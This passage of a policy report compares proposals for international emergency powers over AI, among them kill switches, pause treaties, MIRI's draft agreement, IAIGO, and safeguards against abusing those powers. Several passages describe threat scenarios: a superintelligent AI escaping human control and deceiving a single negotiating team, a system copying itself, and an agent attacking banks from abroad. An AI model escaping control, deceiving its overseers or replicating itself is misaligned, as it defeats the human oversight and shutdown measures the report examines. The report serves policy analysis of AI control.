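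The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 comes closer to that. American and Soviet warships had been harassing one another, with several collisions. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations, signal their intentions, and refrain from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Each side also gave three to five days' warning of exercises that could endanger shipping. The navies exchanged information on incidents through their attachés, and officers met every year to review the past year's cases. Those meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much other contact had stopped.

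Under the naval agreement, both captains could see the other ship and usually knew whose it was. The source of an attack by an AI agent is harder to identify, because the attack may come through computers in several countries, and the government whose company built the model may be the last to learn of it. The agreement's annual meetings would be easier to copy. Engineers from the two countries could review a few real incidents each year, starting with ones as minor as the Medicare breach or the Kimi leak, and find out which ones the other side would have wanted to know about.

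## Proposals to give an AI body emergency authority

The planned channel between the United States and China would let the two governments warn each other about AI incidents. Lawyers, economists and AI safety researchers have proposed emergency arrangements with more members and, in some cases, far more power. The mildest would circulate alerts, while the most drastic would let a government use force against another country's data centre. So far, governments have taken up only milder ideas.

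### Warning and coordination

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, has long argued for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. In an early version of his plan, the agency would alert countries to emergencies. The current version, which he and the computer scientist Wendy Hall set out in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), is more modest. The agency would collect evidence about AI, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments build up their regulators, and provide a trusted place to share information about the most serious risks. Chesterman and Hall do not want it to license every model, and they give it no power to declare an emergency or stop anything.

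Both were involved with the UN advisory body that declined to recommend an agency in 2024. They now want a coalition of willing states, scientists and companies to begin without a universal treaty. They write that the United States and China would be indispensable in the long run but should not be able to delay the start. Without them, the coalition could form fairly soon, but most of the leading AI companies would be based outside it, and its members might often first hear of an incident from the victim. It would help if American and Chinese companies agreed to report incidents directly to the agency.

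Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, an AI policy researcher, suggested in 2023 that AI alerts could follow the model of Interpol's "red notice". When a national police force wants a fugitive, it can ask Interpol to circulate a notice to its members. Interpol's staff check the request against the organisation's rules, and each country decides whether a notice is grounds for an arrest. In an AI version, a government that had found a dangerous model could ask an international body to alert other countries, and each would decide whether to block it. An alert about one named system is easier to act on than a general declaration. But somebody must first identify the system, which may take days if an attack comes through rented computers in several countries.

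In *Living Without an AI Kill Switch*, Ngaire Woods (2026) proposes that the G20 immediately set up rapid-response groups of experts on cyberattacks and biological threats, which would meet regularly before any emergency. This would need neither a treaty nor a new organisation. Members would then organise similar meetings in their own regions. If the United States or China stayed away, Woods argues, the others should go ahead. She was writing after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system. President Trump had said that there should be a "kill switch", and Woods replied that no such simple solution exists any longer.

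Woods proposes that the experts next write basic rules for sharing information and managing a crisis, so that companies and researchers as well as governments could report a threat. An existing international organisation could run the system. Her model is the International Health Regulations, which she says let countries report outbreaks without fear of ostracism or reprisal. That is their aim, but several governments closed their borders to Congolese and Ugandan travellers within days of the 2026 Ebola declaration. If a country reported an AI incident, other governments could similarly ban its companies' models.

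Jon Truby, who works on AI law at the same university as Chesterman, has written in *TIME* about the most extreme case, in which a superintelligent AI escapes human control and technical safeguards fail. According to *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, from the university's Centre for International Law, he wants a UN-backed framework that defines warning signs, triggers and shutdown measures in advance. A single authorised channel would handle containment and communication. Because this might include negotiating with the AI, Truby asks who could legitimately speak for humanity.

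A single channel would presumably keep a company or a frightened government from making its own deal with the system. But it would also leave the AI with only one human team to deceive, and Truby expects such an AI to reason and persuade better than any human team. He finds support for joint action in existing law, which requires states to take reasonable care to prevent serious harm to other countries. This duty gives a government a reason to shut down a dangerous system on its territory, but it does not entitle anyone else to order the shutdown.

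All these plans rely on governments and companies wanting to help, which they may not when their interests clash. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, that every country had an interest in controlling COVID-19, yet governments competed for vaccines and blamed one another. Something similar could happen with defences against AI. Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a limited group, including some American agencies and a few trusted companies, so that they could repair their software first. Countries outside that group also needed to repair theirs. An expert committee could have asked Anthropic to include them, but it would have had no power to overrule a refusal.

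A warning is also of little use to a country that cannot act on it. High-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). An alert network would therefore have to lend experts as well as send warnings, as the IAEA does.

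### Power to halt an AI system

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and outlined their own, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. It would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, ideally including military ones. AI safety institutes, most of which are government bodies that test advanced models, would examine each model at intervals during its development. If they found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that its development paused.

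The abstract gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but the recommendations leave the enforcement of a pause to the states. The institutes' finding would oblige governments to act, which is still more than WHO's Director-General can do. However, the wording leaves a gap when tests are inconclusive. The developer is supposed to convince the institutes that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but a pause follows only if the institutes determine that it does. A developer with inconclusive results could read the condition for a pause as permission to continue.

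The tests are likely to give inconclusive results. Scholefield and colleagues themselves report that testing is an immature science, that small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a model's score, and that Britain's institute does not think tests can certify a system as safe. They also cite research suggesting that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in their own country. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's models, and the rest of the network would have to trust the results.

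The pause also applies only to development, and the outline has no clause on withdrawing a model already in use, so the treaty would work mainly as prevention. Yet a hosted model in public use could cause an emergency as easily as one in training.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, before the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. The current version of their plan is *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025). Regulators would watch for catastrophic risks, raise an alarm if the danger passed an acceptable level, and use a "kill switch" to halt a training run or withdraw a deployed model. The switch would consist of fast lines of communication to developers and the companies that supply their computing power.

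Miotti wants officials to regularly rehearse stopping a training run or withdrawing a model, and to measure how long it takes. This may be the most useful idea in any of the proposals, because a government could start next month with the companies on its own territory. The rehearsals would also produce response times, which are hard to find for the IAEA's exercises.

The plan is less clear about who would use the switch. Some passages give it to world leaders and others to national and international regulators, who might disagree. MAGIC would also run the world's only project to build AGI, since the plan forbids everyone else to train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. MAGIC, which maintains the emergency system, could therefore cause an emergency itself, so an outside body would need the power to shut MAGIC down.

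Christoph (2024) wrote *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. The proposal includes a chapter on emergency powers, which would be held by the Executive Council of IAIGO, a treaty body under the UN. The council could act when an AGI system behaved dangerously, or when unauthorised development threatened global safety. It could order an immediate shutdown, restrict access to computing power worldwide, or impose emergency patches and controls.

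The council's chair and at least two deputy chairs could approve these measures, with advice from a scientific team on call at all hours. The full council would review them within 48 hours. But the same chapter describes a different procedure, in which two-thirds of the available members adopt an emergency measure and the full council reviews it within seven days. Christoph does not explain there when each procedure applies, which a company would need to know if it received a shutdown order signed by three people.

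The chapter also has no rule for a review that ends in deadlock. The council normally decides by consensus, so a single member could end a shutdown after two days if continuing it required consensus, or keep a harmless system off indefinitely if ending the shutdown required consensus. A reverse decision rule with an expiry clause would avoid both results.

Christoph divides crises into three levels, from anomalies that need investigating to risks of human extinction. A crisis at the highest level would automatically trigger a special committee, and the lower levels could give officials practice on minor cases. However, the proposal's definition of AGI development is far too broad for such powers. One of its thresholds is a training run of more than 1,000 petaflop-days, or about 8.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. OpenAI used more than three times as much computation to train GPT-3, a 2020 model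 that few people would now consider dangerous.

IAIGO could suspend violators' access to computing power, restrict trade in AI hardware and fine violators in proportion to their size. An independent panel would hear appeals within 30 days. Enforcement would need the help of governments and cloud companies, since IAIGO would own few of the computers involved. To check that a shutdown would work technically, Christoph would require a system to obey an emergency shutdown command in every test before release. He expected IAIGO to need five to seven years to become fully operational, so it would not be complete before about 2029 even if governments had started at once.

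The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, would stop the research in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members could keep using today's safe applications but would halt further progress towards superintelligence. The draft bans the largest training runs and some kinds of research. Much of it deals with verification, because the parties would not trust one another.

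The draft's emergency power is in an article on "protective actions". If there is credible evidence that somebody, in a member state or outside the coalition, is developing superintelligence or is about to, any member may take necessary and proportionate measures to prevent it. Sanctions and negotiations should normally come first, but when time is short a member can go straight to cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips or a military strike. The member must explain its reasons publicly as soon as security permits, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

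This is the fastest procedure in any of the proposals, because no council has to meet. It is also the most dangerous, since a government could start a war based on its own reading of secret intelligence. A nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed might well ignore its promise not to retaliate. MIRI's researchers accept that the agreement would have serious drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, some risk of authoritarian misuse, the end of America's technological lead and leaks of sensitive information through verification, but they think racing towards superintelligence would be worse.

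| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Measures | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chesterman's agency | Emergencies, in the early version | No emergency decision-maker in the 2026 version | Incident reporting and shared information about risks | None |
| Gutierrez's alerts | A dangerous AI system | On Interpol's model, a government asks and staff approve | Alert to all members | Each country decides how to respond |
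| Woods's G20 groups | Cyberattacks and biological threats that use AI | Governments, advised by their experts | Shared information and joint crisis management | None between states |
| Truby's UN-backed plan | Warning signs and triggers agreed in advance | A single authorised channel | Shutdown and containment | States' existing duties under international law |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | A finding of unacceptable risk in a model above the computing threshold | AI safety institutes | Pause in development | Member states, with inspections and tracking of chips |
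| MAGIC | Risk above an acceptable level, or imminent catastrophe | World leaders or regulators | Halt to training, withdrawal of deployed models | Regulators, through developers and suppliers of computing power |
| IAIGO | Dangerous behaviour by an AGI system, or unauthorised development | Chair and two deputies, or two-thirds of available council members | Shutdown, worldwide limits on computing power, patches | Loss of computing power, trade restrictions, fines |
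| MIRI's draft agreement | Credible evidence of work on superintelligence | Any member state | Sanctions, sabotage, seizure of chips, military strikes | The members themselves |

No major power has agreed to let anyone else halt its AI systems. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and Scholefield and colleagues say theirs would need both the United States and China. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that neither is likely to join soon, because the American government has no incentive to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and the Chinese government cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential models and training methods.

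This objection is serious, but it rests on present politics, which can change. As members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, both countries have accepted, at least on paper, that foreign inspectors can enter any site on their territory at short notice. But they had decided to give up chemical weapons, whereas they both want more of advanced AI, so accepting a power to halt it would be a larger sacrifice. If they did sign, they would also need domestic laws to carry out the orders, and it is currently unclear whether the American government has the authority to switch off a company's model.

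### Preparing existing bodies for a crisis

Woods argues that if governments will not create a body with the power to halt AI, they can at least prepare existing organisations. Wilkinson and colleagues agree, and suggest that the UN's digital technology office write a protocol for AI incidents that cross borders. An organisation can adopt such a protocol within its own mandate, without its members having to negotiate a treaty.

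The AI safety institutes would have the largest role. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give and fund formal crisis duties for the institutes, which have technical staff and agreements with the main companies. The institutes' international network could host rapid-response teams that help diagnose and contain a threat. The first teams would come from allied countries that already share intelligence. Governments would also pass domestic emergency laws that take effect under defined conditions. These laws would let officials demand data quickly or restrict a system for a limited time, subject to the courts.

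These plans would save days of confusion over who should call whom, but they cannot give an organisation new powers. If a government ignored a protocol written by the UN's digital office, the office could only complain. Teams of allies would also leave out China, even though the emergency might start there or require Chinese help.

Wilkinson and colleagues regard such preparation as second best. They believe governments may accept binding rules on AI only after a crisis, when inaction has become worse for them than cooperation. A crisis forces quick decisions and weakens the opponents of a deal, and governments then use whatever text is ready. The researchers therefore want states to draft treaties now, in separate modules that can be combined to suit the event, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. Governments could settle the purpose and main duties in calm conditions, and leave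 the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty until they are ready to approve the treaty.

Supporters of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which cut the use of a group of gases that warm the climate, had a complete draft years before the politics became favourable. This shortened the final negotiations, but the amendment took effect only in January 2019, more than two years after its adoption. A ready-made treaty will mostly help in the months and years after an AI crisis. For the first few hours, governments would need protocols and powers that are already in force.

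History partly supports the crisis argument. Chernobyl led to two conventions within five months, and the financial crisis led to the Financial Stability Board. But COVID-19 killed millions of people, and the researchers themselves judge that it left few or no lasting mechanisms for dealing with similar threats. They attribute this to disputes over the origin of the virus, distrust of experts and a WHO that was already weak. An AI crisis could easily involve all three problems, especially if each side suspected the other's companies.

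These successes are also limited precedents for emergency authority, because neither the IAEA nor the Financial Stability Board can give orders, and oil-importing countries have never used their compulsory sharing system. A crisis may well persuade governments to share information and prepare together, but it seems much less likely to persuade them to take orders. A draft treaty that depends on a halting power could therefore go unadopted even after a disaster.

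Chesterman and Hall write that if the world begins to build serious institutions only after the first AI crisis, it will already have failed. Wilkinson and colleagues also want most of the work done beforehand, but the two groups disagree about what governments can be persuaded to accept without a disaster. Events since March 2026 favour Chesterman and Hall a little. The Chatham House paper described rivalry between the United States and China as having brought talks on global AI governance to a standstill, yet in September the two countries agreed to open an incident channel, although no great disaster had occurred. The channel is not known to oblige either side to do anything, however, so it does not refute the claim that binding rules need a crisis.

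### What governments have endorsed

The official text closest to an emergency mechanism is an appeal that the leaders of Norway and Finland launched in September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, asks UN members to explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed it, according to Global Issues. The original signatories included Australia, whose government learned of the Medicare breach that September, but not the United States or China.

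The power to convene governments is weaker than the power to order a shutdown, but it still matters if an official can use it without permission. Governments refused to give the UN Secretary-General a similar power in 2024, when they dropped the Emergency Platform. A capability threshold might make the power more acceptable, because the trigger would look technical. Someone would still have to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, and the appeal does not specify who. The threshold could also miss some emergencies, since a model below it can do great harm if criminals use it widely enough.

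In Paris on 9 November, six heads of state or government and ten AI companies signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Prime Minister of Canada. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and more leaders signed later. They agreed that better incident reporting was urgent and committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models. They also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and left oversight to those authorities. President Macron wanted companies to accept the declaration's principles as a condition of selling in a market, which could give the principles some force without an international enforcer.

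The UN and Barbados then held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on governments to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing the risks of AI. He wanted them to finish it within a year and to include independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the contents he proposed:

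- safety measures and testing methods that countries have in common;
- clearly defined standards and safeguards;
- a minimum level of transparency;
- independent bodies to evaluate and oversee advanced models;
- support for countries that need help to put all this into practice.

The framework would not give anyone emergency powers, such as the authority to declare an AI emergency, convene governments or order a company to act. Before the summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not as a treaty or regulation. Independent oversight could still help in an emergency if the evaluators spotted a dangerous model early, but the proposal does not specify what would happen next.

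The summit also issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. According to Xinhua, it urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' ability to build and use AI. Participants also asked for support for an international initiative to keep advanced AI under human control, and for stronger institutions to manage and respond to its risks. Xinhua's account includes no emergency power either. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, so the Call would not be binding in any case.

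At the summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, endorsed a national rather than an international power to stop AI. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said that it "has to be a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica. A government could write this into its contracts without waiting for a treaty, and several small countries could gain bargaining power by insisting on the same clause together. The clause would protect Barbados from a service that its own banks and ministries had bought, but not from an agent that attacked those banks from a data centre abroad. To stop that agent, the government would still need help from the company or from the country where the model was running.

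Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to bring governments together and hold them to the deadline. Governments have not yet begun to draft the framework, so the successor could still add emergency response to it. They will probably accept at most a duty to report serious incidents and perhaps a right for the Secretary-General to call an urgent meeting. Governments rejected a standing right of that kind only two years ago, but 135 leaders raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, compared with three in 2017.

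## Abuse, false alarms and control of emergency powers

Governments dropped the UN's Emergency Platform in 2024 partly because they did not want one official to decide that a crisis was under way. They had some reason for distrust, since international bodies have used crises to take powers that nobody had clearly given them, and some have kept those powers for more than twenty years. These bodies can also be wrong about the danger. If one shut down an AI system by mistake, it could cut off the hospitals and businesses that rely on it, which is more serious than the embarrassment a mistaken warning might cause the developer.

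### How international bodies gain and lose emergency powers

In *International authority and the emergency problematique*, the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen (2019) says a body uses emergency powers when it takes on new functions and encroaches on the rights of the states or people under its authority, and justifies this as necessary to avert a threat. This applies whether or not anyone has formally declared an emergency. The travel warnings that WHO issued during SARS in 2003 fit the definition, since WHO's rules did not yet provide for them.

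His main example is Resolution 1373, which the UN Security Council adopted without a public debate less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The deputy ambassador of Colombia, which had a seat on the Council, later said, "Who would dare to say anything in that moment?" The resolution ordered every state to make supporting terrorists a crime, freeze suspects' money and tighten border controls. The Council had previously dealt with particular conflicts, but this resolution in effect legislated for the whole world, with no end date. It drew on a 1999 treaty that most states had not ratified, so the Council imposed rules that those states had been free to refuse.

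Fear made the resolution possible, but Kreuder-Sonnen thinks an international organisation can take such powers only if its strongest members at least acquiesce, because it depends on its members' money and cooperation. The United States did most of the drafting and based the resolution on its own counter-terrorism law, so it had to change almost nothing at home. Governments in some smaller developing countries used the new rules against their domestic opponents.

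The states that benefit from a power have little reason to give it up, and any permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a repeal. The Council legislated again in 2004, on weapons of mass destruction, despite objections from Brazil, India, Pakistan and others. Few people outside universities objected when it legislated on foreign fighters in 2014.

Kreuder-Sonnen concludes in his article that emergency powers tend to become permanent. He chose his three cases (the Security Council, WHO and the European Union's bailouts) to show that the pattern exists, so they can't show how common it is. His later book also covers powers that governments took back. In *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, his summary of the book in E-International Relations, he writes that WHO's members made its SARS powers permanent but restricted its authority after the swine flu pandemic, when many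 thought it had overreacted.

He attributes the difference to whether a power's defenders can persuade others that it is proportionate. This is easier when people still see a serious threat, when the measure seems to work, and when it does not violate anyone's basic rights. The Security Council's global legislation and its sanctions on individual terrorism suspects make a useful comparison, because the same powerful states wanted to keep both. The legislation, which mainly limited the freedom of states, survived. The sanctions deprived people of their property without a hearing, and the Council had to accept limits on them once fear of terrorism had receded.

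The theory rests on six cases, and the winning argument is always likely to look more persuasive in hindsight. But if the theory is right, an AI body's less noticeable powers need the most scrutiny. A shutdown would anger millions of users, whereas few people would notice a requirement that companies hand over their logs, so one introduced in a crisis could last for decades.

Kreuder-Sonnen still does not reject emergency powers. He thinks WHO's assertiveness over SARS probably saved lives. One of his complaints is that international organisations have hardly any rules for emergencies, so they tend to improvise, informally and in secret, when they act. This is a good reason to give an AI body some authority. In a severe AI crisis, powerful governments will probably act whether or not a treaty allows it, and rules agreed beforehand could limit what they do.

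### The terrorism sanctions list and the Kadi case

The Security Council first sanctioned an individual in 2000, and its sanctions list grew quickly after September 2001. Any government could nominate someone it associated with Al-Qaeda or the Taliban without handing over its evidence. A committee of diplomats from the Council's fifteen members approved the name if none of them objected. Every state then had to freeze the person's assets and ban them from travelling. In the early years the committee did not hear the people it listed or tell them why they were listed, and they could appeal only through a government willing to take up their case.

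Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was one of them. The committee listed him in October 2001, the European Union froze his funds, and he sued. A lower EU court dismissed his case in 2005, because UN members must carry out the Council's decisions and the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties. In September 2008 the EU's highest court disagreed, holding that it could review the EU regulation that carried out the Council's resolution, though not the resolution itself.

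The judgment is useful for designing emergency powers because the court accepted the need for speed. According to the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Court annuls the Council regulation freezing Mr Kadi and Al Barakaat's funds* (2008), a freeze has to come as a surprise, so the authorities did not have to hear Kadi or give him reasons beforehand. They did have to give him reasons as soon as possible afterwards, but never did. The court annulled the freeze but left it in force for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure before the money was moved.

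The EU then sent Kadi the UN's summary of reasons, considered his reply and kept his funds frozen. He sued again and won a final judgment in July 2013. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the authorities must prove their reasons if the listed person disputes them (*The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court’s ‘Kadi II’ judgment*, 2013). Most of the allegations were specific enough for Kadi to answer, but nobody had produced any evidence for them. The UN committee had removed him from its list in 2012, eleven years after adding him.

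The litigation put pressure on the Security Council, since its sanctions would have serious gaps if European courts kept striking them down. In December 2009 the Council created an ombudsperson, who gathers information from governments, questions the listed person in person and reports to the committee. The case study *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law* (2022) attributes the reform to outside pressure and a favourable moment early in the Obama presidency, and doubts that the permanent members acted out of conviction.

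Under a reverse decision rule in force since 2011, the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless all fifteen committee members reject it. A dissatisfied member can still take the case to the full Council, where any permanent member can veto the removal. No member had done so when the case study appeared, and *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026) reports that the Council has still never overturned a recommendation. By 2024 the committee had decided 102 cases and granted 71 of the requests (United Nations, 2024).

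Some of the 71 listings removed may have been correct when they were made, because the ombudsperson only asks whether the person is associated with Al-Qaeda or Islamic State now. This lets governments drop a name without admitting a mistake, which is probably why they tolerate the procedure. It also means that someone who was innocent all along gets neither an acknowledgement nor compensation.

Governments have also bypassed the ombudsperson. On her recommendation, the committee removed Ali Ahmed Nur Jim'ale, a Somali businessman, from the terrorism list, but he went straight onto the separate Somalia sanctions list for the same alleged conduct. The ombudsperson has no authority over that list. By Biersteker and van den Herik's count, 536 of the UN's 879 listings were outside the ombudsperson's authority in 2025. All thirteen court challenges to UN listings that ended between 2017 and 2023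 concerned listings of this kind. The two scholars credit the ombudsperson with the lack of challenges to the terrorism list, though the committee had also become more careful about whom it added.

### When a false alarm is worth the risk

A body that never raises a false alarm is probably waiting too long. Suppose that a false alarm costs C, and that a timely declaration in a real emergency averts a loss of B, after subtracting the cost of the response. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real. Declaring brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger:

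p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + B).

With C = 1 and B = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. If officials faced many events that each had exactly this chance of being real, they would be right to declare an emergency every time, even though 50 of every 51 alarms would be false.

B is the harm that the declaration prevents, which may be much less than the total harm from the emergency. If a model's parameters are already on thousands of private computers, an order to its developer may prevent very little of that harm, however terrible it is, and the threshold then rises steeply. The threshold also rises with the harm the measure itself causes, so evidence that justifies a warning may be far too weak to justify a shutdown.

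| Loss averted (B) | Cost of a false alarm (C) | Declare if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 1 | 9% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 50 | 20 | 29% |

The rule ignores how a false alarm affects people's response to later warnings. *The boy who cried wolf*, by Roulston and Smith, adds a "compliance rate", the probability that people act on a warning, to a similar rule for forecasts. If that rate is constant, the threshold stays the same, because low compliance reduces the costs and benefits of a warning in equal proportion. If false alarms lower compliance, the threshold rises. Suppose each false alarm makes governments 10 percentage points less likely to act in the next real emergency, when acting would save 50. This adds an expected loss of 5 to each false alarm, which raises C from 1 to 6 and the threshold from about 2 to about 11 per cent.

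Missing a real emergency damages trust, as false alarms do. WHO found this after its slow response to Ebola in 2014. That is a reason to lower the threshold for declaring an emergency, but nobody knows how much trust an AI body would lose from either mistake.

A more serious omission is the effect of the response to one alarm on what officials hear about the next event. China withheld information from WHO during SARS, as the rules then allowed. If reporting a strange test result could lead to a shutdown, some companies would report later, and some might avoid running the test. Officials would then have worse estimates of p in every later case. A report alone should therefore not lead to a penalty, and an order should require separate evidence.

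The formula also assumes that officials must decide immediately. They can often wait an hour for better evidence, which is sensible if the danger is growing slowly but reckless if a system is copying itself. Because the formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who they fall on, a small country could lose its main AI service to protect a much larger country.

Declaring an emergency can also distract from the underlying problem. *The limits of emergency mechanisms* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2014), published during the Ebola outbreak, warned that treating crises purely as emergencies can mislead. Shutting down an AI model that has been attacking hospitals would not fix the weaknesses in the hospitals' software, and another model could exploit them.

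### Safeguards and their cost in speed

Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen argue in *Securitization and emergency governance in global health* that emergency powers create a slippery slope towards treating more and more problems as threats, and they look for institutional ways to contain this. Most safeguards that an AI body could adopt would slow its response somewhat, but several would cause almost no delay in the first hours.

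In Resolution 1373, the UN Security Council declared terrorism in general a threat to peace, which justified measures against anyone, anywhere, for as long as terrorism exists. An AI body could instead be required to name a particular system and the harm it is about to cause. Such narrow triggers cause the most difficulty at the start of an emergency, since identifying the system could take days if the source of an attack was hidden. A list of known dangers would also miss new ones. A sensible compromise is to let the body issue warnings on loose criteria but require specific evidence for orders.

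An expiry clause mainly reverses who benefits from deadlock, and it does not delay the first order. A permanent member of the UN Security Council can now keep an open-ended measure in force by vetoing its repeal, but if the measure had an end date, a veto would instead block its renewal. The drawback comes later, when officials have to argue about renewal during a crisis, and an order could lapse before engineers have made the system safe. Expiry clauses also need enforcing, as WHO's repeated extensions of its polio advice have shown.

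This arrangement is backwards in the terrorism sanctions. The sanctions have no fixed end, but the Council has to keep renewing the ombudsperson's mandate, so one veto could abolish the office. In May 2026 the committee was still removing names from its sanctions list, including a man born in the late 1930s, according to the United Nations' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026).

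Another safeguard is to let one official declare an emergency but require a separate body to issue the orders. The Security Council does both, so nobody outside it checks whether the threat justifies the measure. Separating the two adds at least one more meeting or telephone call. This might take an hour if the second body has staff on duty and has rehearsed, but it could take days if its members have to consult their governments. When an emergency is moving very fast, the official could issue an order lasting a few hours while the second body decides whether to continue it.

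The Kadi judgments offer a good precedent for publishing reasons, since they let the authorities act first and explain soon afterwards. Confidentiality is a bigger problem than delay, because a full explanation of why an AI model is dangerous might teach criminals how to use it, and governments will not reveal their spies. The EU court deals with this by letting judges see confidential evidence while the person affected receives a summary. But too much secrecy can damage trust. WHO did not name the members of its swine flu committee until the emergency was over, which fed suspicions that vaccine makers had influenced them. A 2011 review found no evidence of wrongdoing, but by then the suspicions had spread widely.

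Review by a court or panel need not delay an order either, if the order stays in force during the review. But the review may end too late to matter. Kadi waited nearly twelve years for his final judgment. Even the improved procedure that the Council approved in 2024 for its other sanctions lists allows up to four months to gather information and then two months of dialogue. An AI company could lose most of its customers in that time, so a panel would need to rule provisionally within days.

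The reviewers also need secure jobs. The UN employed its ombudspersons as consultants on contracts of a year or less, and the post was vacant for almost a year after one resigned in 2017. The ombudsperson told the committee that his office's independence was not fully guaranteed (United Nations, 2023).

Compensation for a mistaken shutdown would make companies more willing to obey an order first and dispute it later, which might save more time than any other safeguard. It would also make officials consider the cost of a false alarm. But officials would become too cautious if the money came from their small budget. Governments could avoid this by paying into a common fund in advance. The fund should not compensate a company whose negligence or false statements caused the alarm.

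### Using an emergency to stop a rival

The temptation to misuse emergency powers would be stronger in AI than in public health. Few governments gain much when a neighbour has an epidemic, but a government or company could gain a lot if a competitor had to suspend its best model for a month. A government whose companies were behind might present secret intelligence about a foreign laboratory and demand an immediate halt. Companies could do something similar. They employ the experts who can best judge whether a rival's model is dangerous, and they could test it in ways designed to make it misbehave.

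No international body yet has the power to halt an AI system, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Kreuder-Sonnen warns that powerful states can use an organisation's emergency powers for their own narrow purposes, and the terrorism sanctions are an example. When the ombudsperson recommended removing Saad al-Faqih, a prominent critic of the Saudi government, from the sanctions list, Saudi Arabia lobbied to keep him on it and telephoned the British prime minister. Twelve of the fifteen committee members, including all five permanent ones, sided with Saudi Arabia. According to *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law*, many of them did not believe that he belonged on the list but did not want to offend an ally. He was removed only because Germany, Guatemala and South Africa refused to join the majority.

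The reverse decision rule protected al-Faqih because it applied to his release. If it had applied to his listing, the same twelve votes would have kept him on the list. An AI body could therefore use a reverse rule to start a short suspension and require a normal vote to extend it.

It could also exclude the accuser and the accused from the vote, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections, and make experts disclose their ties to competitors. Applying any order to every model with the same dangerous ability, including the accuser's own, would discourage governments from inventing a danger. Checking the other models would take time, so the body might have to suspend the first one immediately and test the rest within a few days.

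These rules would do less to prevent the opposite abuse, in which a powerful state protects its own company. If emergency powers depend on the consent of the strongest members, an AI body will find it much easier to stop a model in a small country than one in the United States or China, even when the larger country's model is more dangerous.

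## The cases compared and applied to a fast AI incident

Rules against abuse matter only if an emergency body can also act in time. The six existing arrangements differ greatly in speed, largely because the people who run them control different things.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who decides | Legal force | Fastest action on record | Means of response | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health emergencies (WHO) | Extraordinary event that could spread between countries and may need a joint response | Director-General | Recommendations only, plus a binding duty to notify | Declaration two days after a laboratory confirmed Ebola, May 2026 | Advice; others hold the money, vaccines and staff | Director-General ends it; advice lapses after three months unless extended |
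| Nuclear accidents (1986 conventions) | Release that could endanger another state | State where the accident happens | Binding duty to notify; help is voluntary | Message just over an hour after an earthquake in Japan, January 2024 | Data, forecasts, experts and equipment | No formal end; either side can end assistance |
| Central banks and finance ministries | None | Each authority for itself | Domestic law, and contracts between central banks | Unlimited dollars within three days of the G7 meeting, October 2008 | Loans, guarantees and capital | Swap lines expire, or banks stop using them |
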